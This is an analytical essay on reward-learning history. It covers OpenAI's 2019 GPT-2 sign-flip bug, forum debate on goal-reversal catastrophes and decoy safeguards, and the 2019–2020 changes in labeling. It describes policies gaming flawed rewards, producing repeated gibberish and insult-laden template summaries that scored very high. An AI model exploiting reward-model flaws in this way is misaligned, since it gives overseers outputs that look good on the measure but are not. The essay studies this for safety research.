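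### Designs that could survive a reversed sign

In 2019, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, wrote that the accident made them take more seriously the idea of a bug that reverses the goals of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, had already argued that designers should prepare for such a bug. By "hyperexistential" he meant outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. If an AGI contained an exact description of human values, V, flipping a single sign would make it maximize −V and seek the worst possible future. Yudkowsky argued that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill people without making them suffer. Because this makes the very worst outcomes a narrow target, he thought designers should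 be able to keep well away from them.

One possible protection against a sign error is a decoy. The AI's goal becomes U = V + W, where W treats some harmless event, such as a certain code appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If a bug reversed U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than any other way of destroying it. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might realize such papers would never exist if its own goal didn't mention them, and so leave W out of the goal of any successor it built. A better decoy would be something that happens occasionally anyway, with a weight low enough that the AI would spend only a little effort preventing it.

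He preferred not to describe the worst outcomes to the AI. Designers could give it limited tasks and have it avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labeled examples, people could give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label.

OpenAI's instructions did the opposite on a small scale, because they singled out one kind of text as especially bad. Suppose 10 percent of the starting model's output in the toy example is gloomy text with a reward of −1, which reduces ordinary text to 79 percent. With r reversed, the policy still writes explicit text 95 percent of the time. If explicit text also has a reward of −1, the figure drops to about 5 percent.

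When the code works, this protection makes the policy less reliable at avoiding explicit text. With the correct signs and a reward of −1, the policy would write explicit text about once in 1,100 outputs, compared with less than once in 400,000 with a reward of −4. A reward that doesn't distinguish the worst text from merely bad text can't train a model to avoid the worst text as strongly.

### How likely a catastrophe would be

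In 2020, Anirandis, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, asked how likely a bug was to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, and cited OpenAI's accident as a reason to think the chance might not be negligible. Commenters argued in several replies that it was tiny. One pointed out that everything else in the AI would have to work almost perfectly for a single reversed sign to matter so much. The same commenter worried more about subtle flaws that nobody was looking for, and thought GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad. The point about GPT-2 is a reasonable correction to OpenAI's phrase, because the policy wrote the worst text only by the standards of one set of labeling instructions, and a language model could write far worse text.

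Another reply predicted that developers would notice the problem and turn the system off, and wrongly cited OpenAI as having done so. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

In that reply, the commenter put the risk at less than one in a million for an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on a reversed goal, and wrote that such a system usually just fails to learn. The commenter found the bug more plausible for an AI that already knew a lot about the world and then followed a programmed goal literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way.

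OpenAI's accident falls somewhere between these two cases. The reward came from human judgments, so nobody had programmed a definition of good text. But GPT-2 could write fluently before it received any reward, and the reversed reward only had to select from the kinds of text it could already produce. Developers can't count on a reversed goal to prevent a model trained in this order from learning.

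Others in the discussion were less reassured. One participant lowered their estimate from roughly one in 3,000 to a tenth of that, but was still worried. Another pointed out that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company, and suggested that an extra hour reading the code could have caught it. Someone replied, agreeing that similar bugs would happen again but expecting little harm from them. They also warned that a campaign about sign errors might make AI researchers more likely to dismiss concerns about AI risk.

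Anirandis later decided that developers would probably catch such an obvious error before releasing a system, and worried more about errors introduced afterward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a setting in a database but doesn't update all the programs that use it, and an AI that is still learning starts working against its own goal.

Anirandis also noticed that Yudkowsky's decoy works only if the bug reverses the whole goal. If the bug reverses V but not W, the AI will avoid the decoy and pursue the worst outcome anyway. OpenAI's accident was a partial reversal of this sort, since its net effect was to reverse r but not the KL penalty. A decoy would have worked there only if it had been part of r.

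Stuart Armstrong proposed another design, which Anirandis quoted. In it, U measures how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1, and X is a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI is meant to maximize X times U. If the sign is correct, it sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If a bug makes it minimize the product instead, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible, because the lowest possible product is −1.

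Armstrong's design guards against a sign error in how the AI uses U, but not against one in how it learns U. For example, if code followed the reward model's loss as Ziegler and colleagues misprinted it, the AI would pursue the text that labelers rejected, whichever way it set X.

### Later retellings

In 2022, a contributor to an AI alignment forum compared OpenAI's accident with an experiment at a drug-discovery company. The company's software normally searched for molecules that were biologically active but not toxic. To find out how dangerous the software could be, the company's researchers made it favor toxic molecules instead. Within six hours, it had generated one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many other molecules that it predicted would be deadlier.

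In both cases, the reversal affected a measure of harm but not the part of the objective that kept the output usable, which was the KL penalty in OpenAI's case and biological activity in the drug researchers' case. But the drug researchers reversed the measure on purpose, and used their knowledge of chemistry to choose what kind of activity to look for. Their experiment is good evidence that a model trained to avoid harm can help someone cause it, but it provides no evidence about how often this would happen by accident.

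Gwern (2023) summarized the incident in one sentence, saying that a sign error made OpenAI accidentally train a model to maximize obscenity instead of minimizing it. The summary gets the cause right but misstates the goal. OpenAI was training the model to write happy text, and obscenity became the target only because the labelers' instructions treated it as strongly negative. The summary also omits the KL penalty, so it doesn't explain why the model didn't write gibberish.

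An animated video brought the episode to a wider audience in January 2024. A co-author named Jai wrote the script with Writer's help, and Writer (2024) published it in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*. The script explains the double reversal well. One error turns a "coach" for coherent writing into its opposite, and a second reverses the whole reward, which restores the coherence coach but leaves the coach for human values reversed. The script acknowledges that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, but it fills in several.

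| In the video | In the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted to make GPT-2 follow human values | The task was to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way |
| One researcher made a typo | A code refactor introduced a bug |
| The researcher changed the code one night before going home | The authors were asleep while the model trained |
| The change may have deleted a single minus sign | No description of the faulty code |
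| Labelers kept rejecting explicit text, which made the policy write more of it | No account of what labelers saw or did during the run |

The feedback loop in the last row is possible, but it requires labelers to judge new outputs during training and to compare explicit text with something else. On the style tasks, the team tried both online collection, which meets the first condition, and offline collection, which doesn't. When all four continuations are explicit, choosing the least bad one gives the reward model no information about how explicit text compares with ordinary text. However, to measure progress, the team regularly mixed two outputs from the starting model with two from the policy, and added these comparisons to the training data, which could have sustained the loop. Ratings from 1 to 10 could have sustained it more directly.

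The labelers' job was to supply judgments. They had no way to stop the run, which is why the researchers proposed the Andon cord, and the people who could have stopped it were asleep. The accident therefore can't show whether human oversight would have failed, although the video ends by arguing that OpenAI's researchers kept "humans in the loop as a failsafe" and that this made no difference.

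## 2019–2020: better labels, and whether they ended the copying

Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor labels had limited their 2019 results more than anything else, and that the half-hour turnaround for labels collected online had made the problem worse. They often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended.

Online collection also made the experiments hard to run. Sampling, labeling, reward model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. The team often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switch back. They planned to collect labels in batches instead. Labelers would judge outputs from the starting model, and the team would train a reward model on those judgments and keep it fixed while the policy trained. Labelers would then judge a new batch from the new policy, and the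 cycle would repeat. Nobody would have to hurry, and quality control would be simpler.

The 2019 experiments can't show how much the time pressure hurt, because the team expected to need online collection and imposed the same deadline on the offline experiments. Labelers preferred the online policies to the offline ones about 65 percent of the time, but that measures the value of judging up-to-date outputs and doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

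The other lesson was that comparing summaries is an ambiguous task. One summary may leave out the main point while another gets a name wrong, and two honest people can disagree about which is worse. This makes it hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities, and averaging more labels doesn't fully fix this. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it. People who disagree about which flaw is worse may still agree that both flaws are real.

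### Slower labeling and closer supervision

Six of the 2019 paper's eight authors also worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which OpenAI published a year later. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, that the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, so it had invested heavily in better data.

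The team switched entirely to batches. They hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid the contractors by the hour, so a labeler earned nothing extra by rushing. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

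Before comparing two summaries, labelers read them without the original post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This helped them notice ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story. It probably also made the suspected 2019 shortcut less tempting, since labelers had to think about what a summary meant before they had any source text to match it against. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

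Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure how often labelers agreed. The researchers sometimes answered the same questions themselves. They discussed hard cases with labelers in a chat room, during office hours and on video calls, and they fired the weakest performers. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, they included comparisons between the same two kinds of summaries in most batches. Labelers could report problems in a comment space on the labeling website, but they still had no way to stop a training run.

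The team only partly acted on the lesson about ambiguity. Labelers still chose between whole summaries, and apart from a small set of edits used for testing, the team left corrections and explanations for future work. But the instructions became much more detailed, listing six qualities roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The printed excerpt doesn't mention copying, and its style criterion even favors summaries written in the same style as the post. However, it ranks capturing the post's essence above accuracy, so a copied sentence that is true but misses the point should rank below a summary that captures it.

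Even trained labelers found some comparisons hard. The researchers illustrated this with a post by a woman who worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. According to one of the two summaries, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other stays close to her words about crying and causing offense, but the researchers thought it missed the essence of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

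### Whether labelers now agreed with researchers

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent (±2 points) of pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73 percent (±4 points). In 2019, labelers and researchers had agreed on only 38 percent of Reddit summaries.

The 38 and 77 percent agreement rates aren't directly comparable. Labelers in 2020 picked the better of two summaries instead of the best of four, which raises chance agreement from 25 to 50 percent. The 2020 rate also excludes comparisons that either person considered a tie, which probably removes many of the hardest cases.

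A rough correction for chance is to divide each pair's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the 2019 labelers and researchers, this gives (38 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 17 percent.

| Pair | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
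| Two labelers | 46% | 28% | 69% | 37% |

The correction doesn't make the two tasks equivalent, but the researchers' agreement with one another is a useful check. After correction, it hardly changed between the tasks, while labelers' agreement with the researchers tripled.

The order of the rows also changed, with or without the correction. In 2019, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, a sign that they had their own idea of a good summary. In 2020, they agreed with researchers more often than with each other. The evidence is weaker across the whole 2020 training set, where labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time and with each other 72 percent of the time.

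Labelers' high agreement with the researchers was partly guaranteed, because the team trained them to agree and dropped those who didn't. This agreement shows that the labelers had learned the researchers' preferences, but not whether those preferences were good.

*SummEval* provides independent evidence that agreement among labelers is not enough to ensure good labels. Crowd workers and three experts rated the same news summaries with the same instructions. At first the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did (0.49 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Since they could see each other's scores, some of that increase may have been conformity. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers agreed about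 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

### How much the new models copied

To measure copying, the 2020 team calculated the percentage of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appeared in the source in the same order. A summary made of whole sentences copied in order would score close to 100 percent. The 2019 measure counted only sentences copied in full, so the figures from the two years can't be compared directly. The supervised models in this table learned from Reddit summaries, and the feedback models are those same models after further training on human judgments.

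| Model | Size | Word pairs copied, TL;DR | Word pairs copied, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.3B | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| Pretrained | 6.7B | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised | 1.3B | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Supervised | 6.7B | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Feedback | 1.3B | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Feedback | 6.7B | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Neither feedback model could have copied whole sentences from Reddit posts nearly as often as the 2019 policy, which did so 71 percent of the time. The larger one copied less than both the supervised model it started from and the pretrained model. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 70 percent of the time, and rated them above the supervised model's on accuracy, coverage and coherence. This is progress over 2019, when there was little evidence that human labels had taught any model to be accurate in its own words.

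In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to how OpenAI measured this success. The same labelers seem to have supplied both the training judgments and the final evaluations, so it was no surprise that they liked a model trained to please them. Ziegler and colleagues had the same worry about their own policy's 96 percent win rate against the Reddit references. In 2020, labelers and researchers agreed on 73 percent of the comparisons in the main evaluation. The 70 percent win rate is therefore more credible than the 96 percent one, though OpenAI had still taught the labelers which summaries to prefer.

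The smaller feedback model learned from the same labels as the larger one, but it copied more than its supervised starting model on both Reddit posts and news. If better labels alone had ended the copying, both feedback models should have copied less.

The labelers' choices suggest why better labels didn't end the copying. When labelers compared two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, they picked the one that copied more 58 percent of the time. Researchers did so 62 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points, so the preference wasn't unique to the labelers. Labelers picked the summary that copied more 56 percent of the time when both came from the 6.7B supervised model, and 53 percent of the time, barely distinguishable from chance, when both came from the 6.7B feedback model.

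This pattern fits the explanation that copying is an easy way to be accurate. If a model makes mistakes when it paraphrases, careful readers will often prefer text it copied, so even good labels would reward copying. Readers have less reason to prefer copied text as the model's paraphrases improve.

### What else had changed

OpenAI's researchers noted that the 2019 team had trained online and ended up with a highly extractive model. They then listed what they had done differently: larger models, batches, closer agreement with labelers and changes to the algorithm. They never claimed outright that better labels had ended the copying, and because they made these changes together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

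The starting model probably mattered a great deal. The combined model of 2019, which started from supervised training, copied 6 percent of its sentences on Reddit and 30 percent on news, far less than the policy that started from pretrained GPT-2. Both learned from the same number of labels, collected by the same company with the same instructions. Most of the copying had disappeared before OpenAI changed its labeling process. All the 2020 feedback models also started from supervised training.

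It isn't clear why this made such a difference, and Ziegler and colleagues offered no explanation. The supervised model copied about as often as pretrained GPT-2 on Reddit and twice as often on news, so the reason isn't that supervised training made copying rare to begin with.

The 2019 labels still encouraged copying. On both datasets, the combined model copied about twice as often as the supervised model it started from. In 2020, feedback also increased copying in the 1.3B model and reduced it only in the 6.7B model. The supervised start therefore seems to explain most of the drop in copying, and model size seems to explain why feedback finally reduced it. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI reported only one final policy of each size.

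The reward model's training data also changed. In 2019, labelers chose only among model outputs, but in 2020 about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a human-written reference summary. A reward model trained on these could learn directly that people like a good paraphrase, even if the policy rarely produced one.

The 2020 team also changed the task. They removed duplicate posts, kept only communities that a general reader could understand, and used only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Summaries shorter than 16 tokens had usually been poor. The 2020 policies could write at most 48 tokens, while the 2019 policies had written 55 to 75. Whole sentences from a Reddit post quickly use up 48 tokens, so copying them had become a worse strategy regardless of who did the labeling.

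The team tested whether cleaner data would help. Removing the labels that labelers were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with researchers did not improve it. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more summaries. At this stage, they needed additional labels more than cleaner ones. These tests don't show that training the labelers was unnecessary, because every labeler in them had already completed the training.

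Readers at the time disagreed about the cause. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in a discussion titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, listed the main changes as the effort put into labels, the switch to batches and the supervised start. It concluded that data quality becomes very important at scale, but wrongly described the 2019 labelers as Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In the comments on *on learning to summarize*, one reader credited both better labels and larger models.

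Another commenter, who had tried OpenAI's earlier method on music, doubted that labels were the main problem. This person had judged every sample personally, so the labeler's taste could not differ from the designer's, but the reward model still failed to learn what they liked. They suspected that a larger model would have learned more from the same number of labels. This is only one person's experience on a different task, but it separates label quality from model size, which OpenAI's experiments did not.

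The team could have separated them by training a policy from the pretrained model on the new labels, or by training the new models on labels collected the old way. They published neither experiment. Either would have required substantial resources. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set, and training the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of running one AI processor for 320 days.

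### Lead-3 again

Lead-3 allows a cleaner comparison of the two groups of labelers because its summaries don't depend on the size or training of any model. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM reference summaries 89 percent of the time, and the researchers thought the labelers were wrong. If hurried labelers had simply been rewarding copied text, trained labelers should have preferred the references.

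Better labels did not end the copying. In 2020, labelers gave lead-3, which simply copies an article's first three sentences, an average of 6.23 out of 7, the highest score of any system in the comparison. The reference summaries averaged 5.54, even though labelers had instructions to care less about whether sentences flowed together, so that they wouldn't penalize the references for having started out as bullet points.

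OpenAI's researchers were surprised, and checked a sample of 143 judgments for labeler mistakes. In 20 cases, labelers had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference, while the reverse happened in only 7. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and found they made sense. Thirteen of the references left out a key point of the article, ten added information that wasn't in it, and some did both.

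The likely cause was that the references were "highlights" that news sites displayed with their articles, often written for people who had already read the headline, which the dataset leaves out. One article was about a technology company that hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The reference described the robots, which were made of old car parts and had cameras for heads, but didn't mention the company or the event. Labelers gave the reference a 3 and lead-3 a 7.

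Length explained much of the gap. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters, while the references averaged 314. The researchers estimated that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which would have removed about four-fifths of its advantage. But they pointed out that even a tie would have been awkward for the field, because copying the first three sentences would then work as well as a model that imitated the references perfectly.

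The 2019 labelers therefore deserve less blame for their judgments of news summaries. People with better instructions, more time and regular feedback made the same judgments, and researchers who checked their work mostly agreed. The 2019 team had trusted the references too much. Some of the 2019 labelers still may not have read carefully, since someone who only looked for copied text would also have picked lead-3.

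Trained labelers did not reward copying itself, either. When they compared two summaries of the same article from a supervised news model, they chose the one that copied more 50 percent of the time, the same as chance. They liked lead-3 for its content and coverage.

The results on Reddit are less favorable to the 2019 labelers. They had preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries 97 percent of the time, but in 2020 the extractive baselines, which copied either the post's title or its first two sentences, did poorly. In three printed examples, the trained labelers gave the two-sentence summaries a perfect 7 for accuracy but only 3, 1 and 2 overall, which shows that they could recognize a true summary that missed the point. One summary gave the ages of the writer and her boss and explained that she had two jobs, but left out the scheduling mistake she was asking about.

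This still isn't a fair test of the 2019 labelers. The 2020 set of references left out the shortest and worst ones, and the baseline copied two sentences instead of three. About 60 percent of the posts came from two relationship forums, where posts often begin with ages and background before reaching the problem. The change in results fits the suspicion that many labelers in 2019 were taking a shortcut, but differences in the posts and references could explain part of it.

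The new project also avoided training on the news dataset where copying had been worst. OpenAI trained only on Reddit posts because simple extractive methods already did so well on news, and then tested the finished models on news without further training. The project therefore didn't test what a policy would learn from trained labelers' judgments of news summaries. Since those labelers rated lead-3 above every other system, the policy might well have learned to copy the opening sentences again.

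### Longer summaries

The labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI, this led the policies to write summaries as long as the rules allowed. The team had expected length to affect the results, which was one reason it used only references of 24 to 48 tokens. The limit kept the policies from becoming more verbose and left enough references of similar length for a comparison.

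To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted which of two summaries labelers would prefer, based on which systems wrote them and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal in this model, the 6.7B feedback model's estimated win rate against the references fell from 70 to 65 percent. Length explained about a third of the feedback model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

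Length explained only part of the improvement, since the feedback model did better than the supervised one at every length the team examined. Model size did not fully explain it either. The 1.3B feedback model beat the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times larger.

The added length was not clearly a flaw. A longer summary can include more of the post, and the feedback models improved most on coverage. The instructions also put conciseness fifth out of six qualities, so a labeler who chose the fuller summary was following them. As with copying in 2019, the policy learned a behavior that the labelers had reason to like. But this time the researchers measured how much length contributed to the results and reported them with and without its effect.

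Length mattered more for news summaries. Between two summaries from the same supervised news model, labelers chose the longer one 62 percent of the time. The 1.3B reward model, trained on tens of thousands of human judgments of Reddit summaries, predicted their choices 65 percent of the time, only slightly better than always picking the longer summary.

Correcting for length could also help the feedback model. Its news summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25, below the references' 5.54, but OpenAI's announcement reported that it did better than the references after accounting for length. That claim relies on a guess about longer summaries, which the model rarely wrote. The references were almost twice as long on average, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* cautions that models with such different lengths are hard to compare directly. The reward model had also learned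 to favor long summaries even more strongly than the labelers did.

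## 2019–2020: text that scored high and read badly

Small differences between a reward model and labelers, such as the reward model's stronger preference for length, matter more the harder a policy trains, because exploiting them accounts for a growing share of the reward left to gain. OpenAI's researchers let this go much further than usual in two tests, removing the KL penalty in 2019 and weakening it in 2020. Both times, the policy wrote terrible text that received very high scores.

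### Nonsense with a 99.97 percent positive score

For the 2019 test, Ziegler and colleagues used the Amazon review classifier that had served as their artificial labeler. Its score was the natural logarithm of the odds that a text was positive, so a score of 0 meant even odds and each additional point multiplied the odds by about 2.7. The policy continued excerpts from books, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

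The text reached an average score of about 8, which means a 99.97 percent chance that it was positive. The paper prints two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are identical: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end. Two of them follow a conversation about whether a man had been on a plane that exploded.

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the missing KL penalty splits into two parts:

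−β KL(π, ρ) = β · H(π) + β · (average of log ρ)

Here H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π, which measures how varied the policy's outputs are. The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that was already fairly likely under the starting model.

The researchers also tried rewarding variety alone, replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus and aiming for 30 nats. Over a 24-token continuation, that is as much variety as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every step. The continuations differed from one another but were still gibberish. All six printed examples include "Love this ride instantly", mixed with names and word fragments such as "prisingly". The average score was again about 8. Variety alone didn't keep the text readable, so the penalty must do so mostly through its second term.

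The classifier had learned to distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Both kinds are mostly ordinary English, so training probably did not teach it to score nonsense low. The phrase "Love this ride" also sounds like part of a review.

With the penalty, the policy trained on the classifier wrote normal sentences, but some of them still read like reviews. In one excerpt, a woman rose calmly to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar, and the policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room." Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to this one 77 percent of the time.

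Seven of that policy's nine published continuations mention a smile, compared with none of the starting model's nine. Labelers were looking for happy text, so they had good reason to pick continuations that mentioned smiles, and nine samples are too few to prove much. But the samples suggest that a policy's writing can become narrower even at a modest divergence of 10 nats, which the team normally allowed.

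### When more training made summaries worse

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) examined how far a policy could train against a reward model before the scores became useless. The researchers trained several policies against the same reward model with different values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

The 2020 reward models learned from pairs of summaries, for which the 2019 rule for predicting choices becomes

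P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The team shifted the scores so that reference summaries averaged 0. If a summary scores 2 and the reference scores 0, the predicted chance that a labeler will prefer the summary is 88 percent. The team could therefore check the reward model's predictions directly against labelers' choices. Values of β from 2019 and 2020 aren't comparable, because the scores were in different units.

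The summaries improved with light training against the reward model. With more training, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers' preference for the summaries fell short of the predictions and then declined. Eventually, policies with higher scores wrote summaries that labelers liked less. Training against a reward model past the point where higher scores mean better text is called over-optimization.

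The average reward kept rising as the team lowered β, so the team could find the turning point only by asking people to judge the new summaries.

The paper lists the settings of three policies trained against this reward model and prints samples from a far more extreme policy, with a divergence of about 250 nats. The table compares these policies with the final models, which were trained against later reward models. Its last column spreads the divergence over 48 tokens, the maximum summary length, to show how many times more likely a typical token became.

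| Policy | β | Divergence from starting model | Typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test policy | 0.10 | 3.8 nats | 1.1 times |
| Test policy | 0.07 | 9.4 nats | 1.2 times |
| Test policy | 0.05 | 19.0 nats | 1.5 times |
| Extreme test policy | Not listed | About 250 nats | About 180 times |
| Final 1.3B policy | 0.05 | 18.0 nats | 1.5 times |
| Final 6.7B policy | 0.05 | 14.0 nats | 1.3 times |

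Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the divergence five times as large. By rough extrapolation, a policy would need a β of about 0.015 to reach 250 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty for that much divergence would be 12.5 points of reward. To offset it, a summary's score would have to rise enough for the reward model to predict odds of more than 250,000 to 1 in its favor.

The reward model in this test, rm3, had 1.3 billion parameters and had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the final dataset. Most of these comparisons involved human-written references or summaries from supervised models. The most heavily optimized summaries in them came from a policy only 3.2 nats from its own starting model. The labels therefore gave rm3 almost no information about how to score the kind of text a policy writes at 250 nats. The policy at that distance seems to have reached the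 kind of absurdly high score that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned about.

OpenAI published this curve for only one reward model, so it doesn't show whether a larger model or more labels would have moved the turning point. Researchers measured those effects later. But unlike the copying, the basic result doesn't depend on a subtle judgment about quality, because anyone who reads the extreme policy's summaries can see that they are bad.

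### "pls halp"

The paper prints eight of these summaries, all with the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something annoying despite a "reasonable compromise offer???". This is "negatively effecting" some part of life. The writer wants to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy" and begs for help.

| Feature | Summaries out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Three question marks in a row | 8 |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
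| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| "pls" | 8 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| A mention of compromise | 6 |
| "pls halp" | 5 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. The topics do survive, but comparison with the references suggests that some of the facts don't:

| Reference summary | Extreme policy's summary |
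|---|---|
| A landlord hasn't fixed the writer's fridge for a month | The landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" |
| A 28-year-old man wants to learn gymnastics | He keeps putting it off, which hurts him "academically" |
| A girlfriend is secretive on social networks | A girlfriend is "obsessively snooping" |
| People keep asking about the writer's scars | The writer wants to change their own "dumbass" behavior |
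| Someone laid off a year ago is in debt and can't get motivated | A "kid" puts off getting a job for "medical reasons" |

The summary about the fridge is rude but fair. In the third row, the girlfriend is prying instead of hiding things, and in the fourth, the blame falls on the person with the scars instead of the people asking questions. The paper doesn't print the posts, so some of the added details may come from them.

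This policy scored well with a fixed template that had room for a few details from each post, whereas the 2019 policy settled on one string for every input. The difference probably comes from the two rewards. A sentiment classifier can give the same cheerful nonsense a high score after any excerpt, but a reward model for summaries scores each summary against its post, so a summary that never mentioned the landlord or the fridge would probably have scored badly.

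*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay about language models that keep producing the same few outputs, jokes that the template works well for almost any post asking for advice. The essay also quotes the plea to change a "policy at work" and asks, apparently as another joke, whether this is situational awareness, since "policy" is also the technical term for the model. In the summaries, "policy" refers to the behavior of people such as roommates and girlfriends, and nothing suggests that the model was writing about itself.

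### Flaws in the reward model

The 2020 team also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was supposed to be clearly better. The table shows how often each reward model gave the better summary the higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal summary | The same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | The title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
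| The post's title | The post's title, repeated | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Reference summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both models could usually tell who had done what to whom, and they almost never confused one post's title with another's. They made more mistakes on artificial summaries. The larger model did worse on one of them, giving the higher score to a title written twice about 42 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the smaller model.

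The last test used only posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and usually don't ask for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the 1.3B model still scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added. This is probably because most of its training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice. The instructions told labelers that a good summary serves the same purpose as the post, so labelers had good reason to favor summaries that ended with the writer's question. The smaller reward model seems to have learned to favor such questions whether or not the post asked for advice.

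Its preference for length appeared in another test. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which.

| Edited version preferred by | When the edit made it shorter | When the edit made it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Other labelers | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| 1.3B reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |

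The reward models nearly matched people at recognizing improvements that added words but missed many that removed them. For edits that removed words, the paper's main text gives slightly different figures, 62.6 percent for the 6.7B model and 76.4 percent for people, but the gap is similar.

Small edits could also cause errors in a reward model's scores. One summary described a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended with the writer losing a good friend. A labeler changed that last "friend" to "phone", and the score fell by 0.64. Under the reward model's rule, that drop cut the summary's odds of winning a comparison almost in half.

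Some of these flaws resemble the extreme policy's summaries. The summaries are long, as a reward model that favors length would encourage, and "pls halp" serves the same purpose as "What should I do?". The policy plausibly found these two preferences and exploited them as far as it could. This is an inference, because the table's results appear to come from the final reward models, while the extreme policy trained against rm3, which was the same size as the smaller final model but had less data. The resemblance also doesn't extend to repeated titles, which the 1.3B model rarely preferred and the extreme policy's summaries don't contain.

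None of the published tests explains the insults or the misspellings. The instructions asked for summaries in the style of the original post, and people on Reddit do write "pls", so the reward model could have learned to give higher scores to summaries with a little slang. That would hardly explain "thoghtwise". The paper doesn't report a more direct test, such as removing one feature at a time from the eight summaries and measuring how much each score fell.

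### Choosing the best of many summaries

The team also optimized against the reward model in a simpler way, without training the policy. In best-of-N, a supervised model writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

The divergence this produces has an exact formula. Imagine ranking all the summaries that the supervised model could write for a post by their scores, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given summary. For a single random summary, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 summaries must all score lower. The average logarithm of that density is the divergence:

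KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For N = 2,048, the largest N the team tried, it is 6.6 nats. Best-of-N can make a summary at most N times as likely as it was before, so it cannot easily reach the bizarre text that a policy can learn to write. Reaching 250 nats this way would require the supervised model to write about 10¹⁰⁹ summaries of each post.

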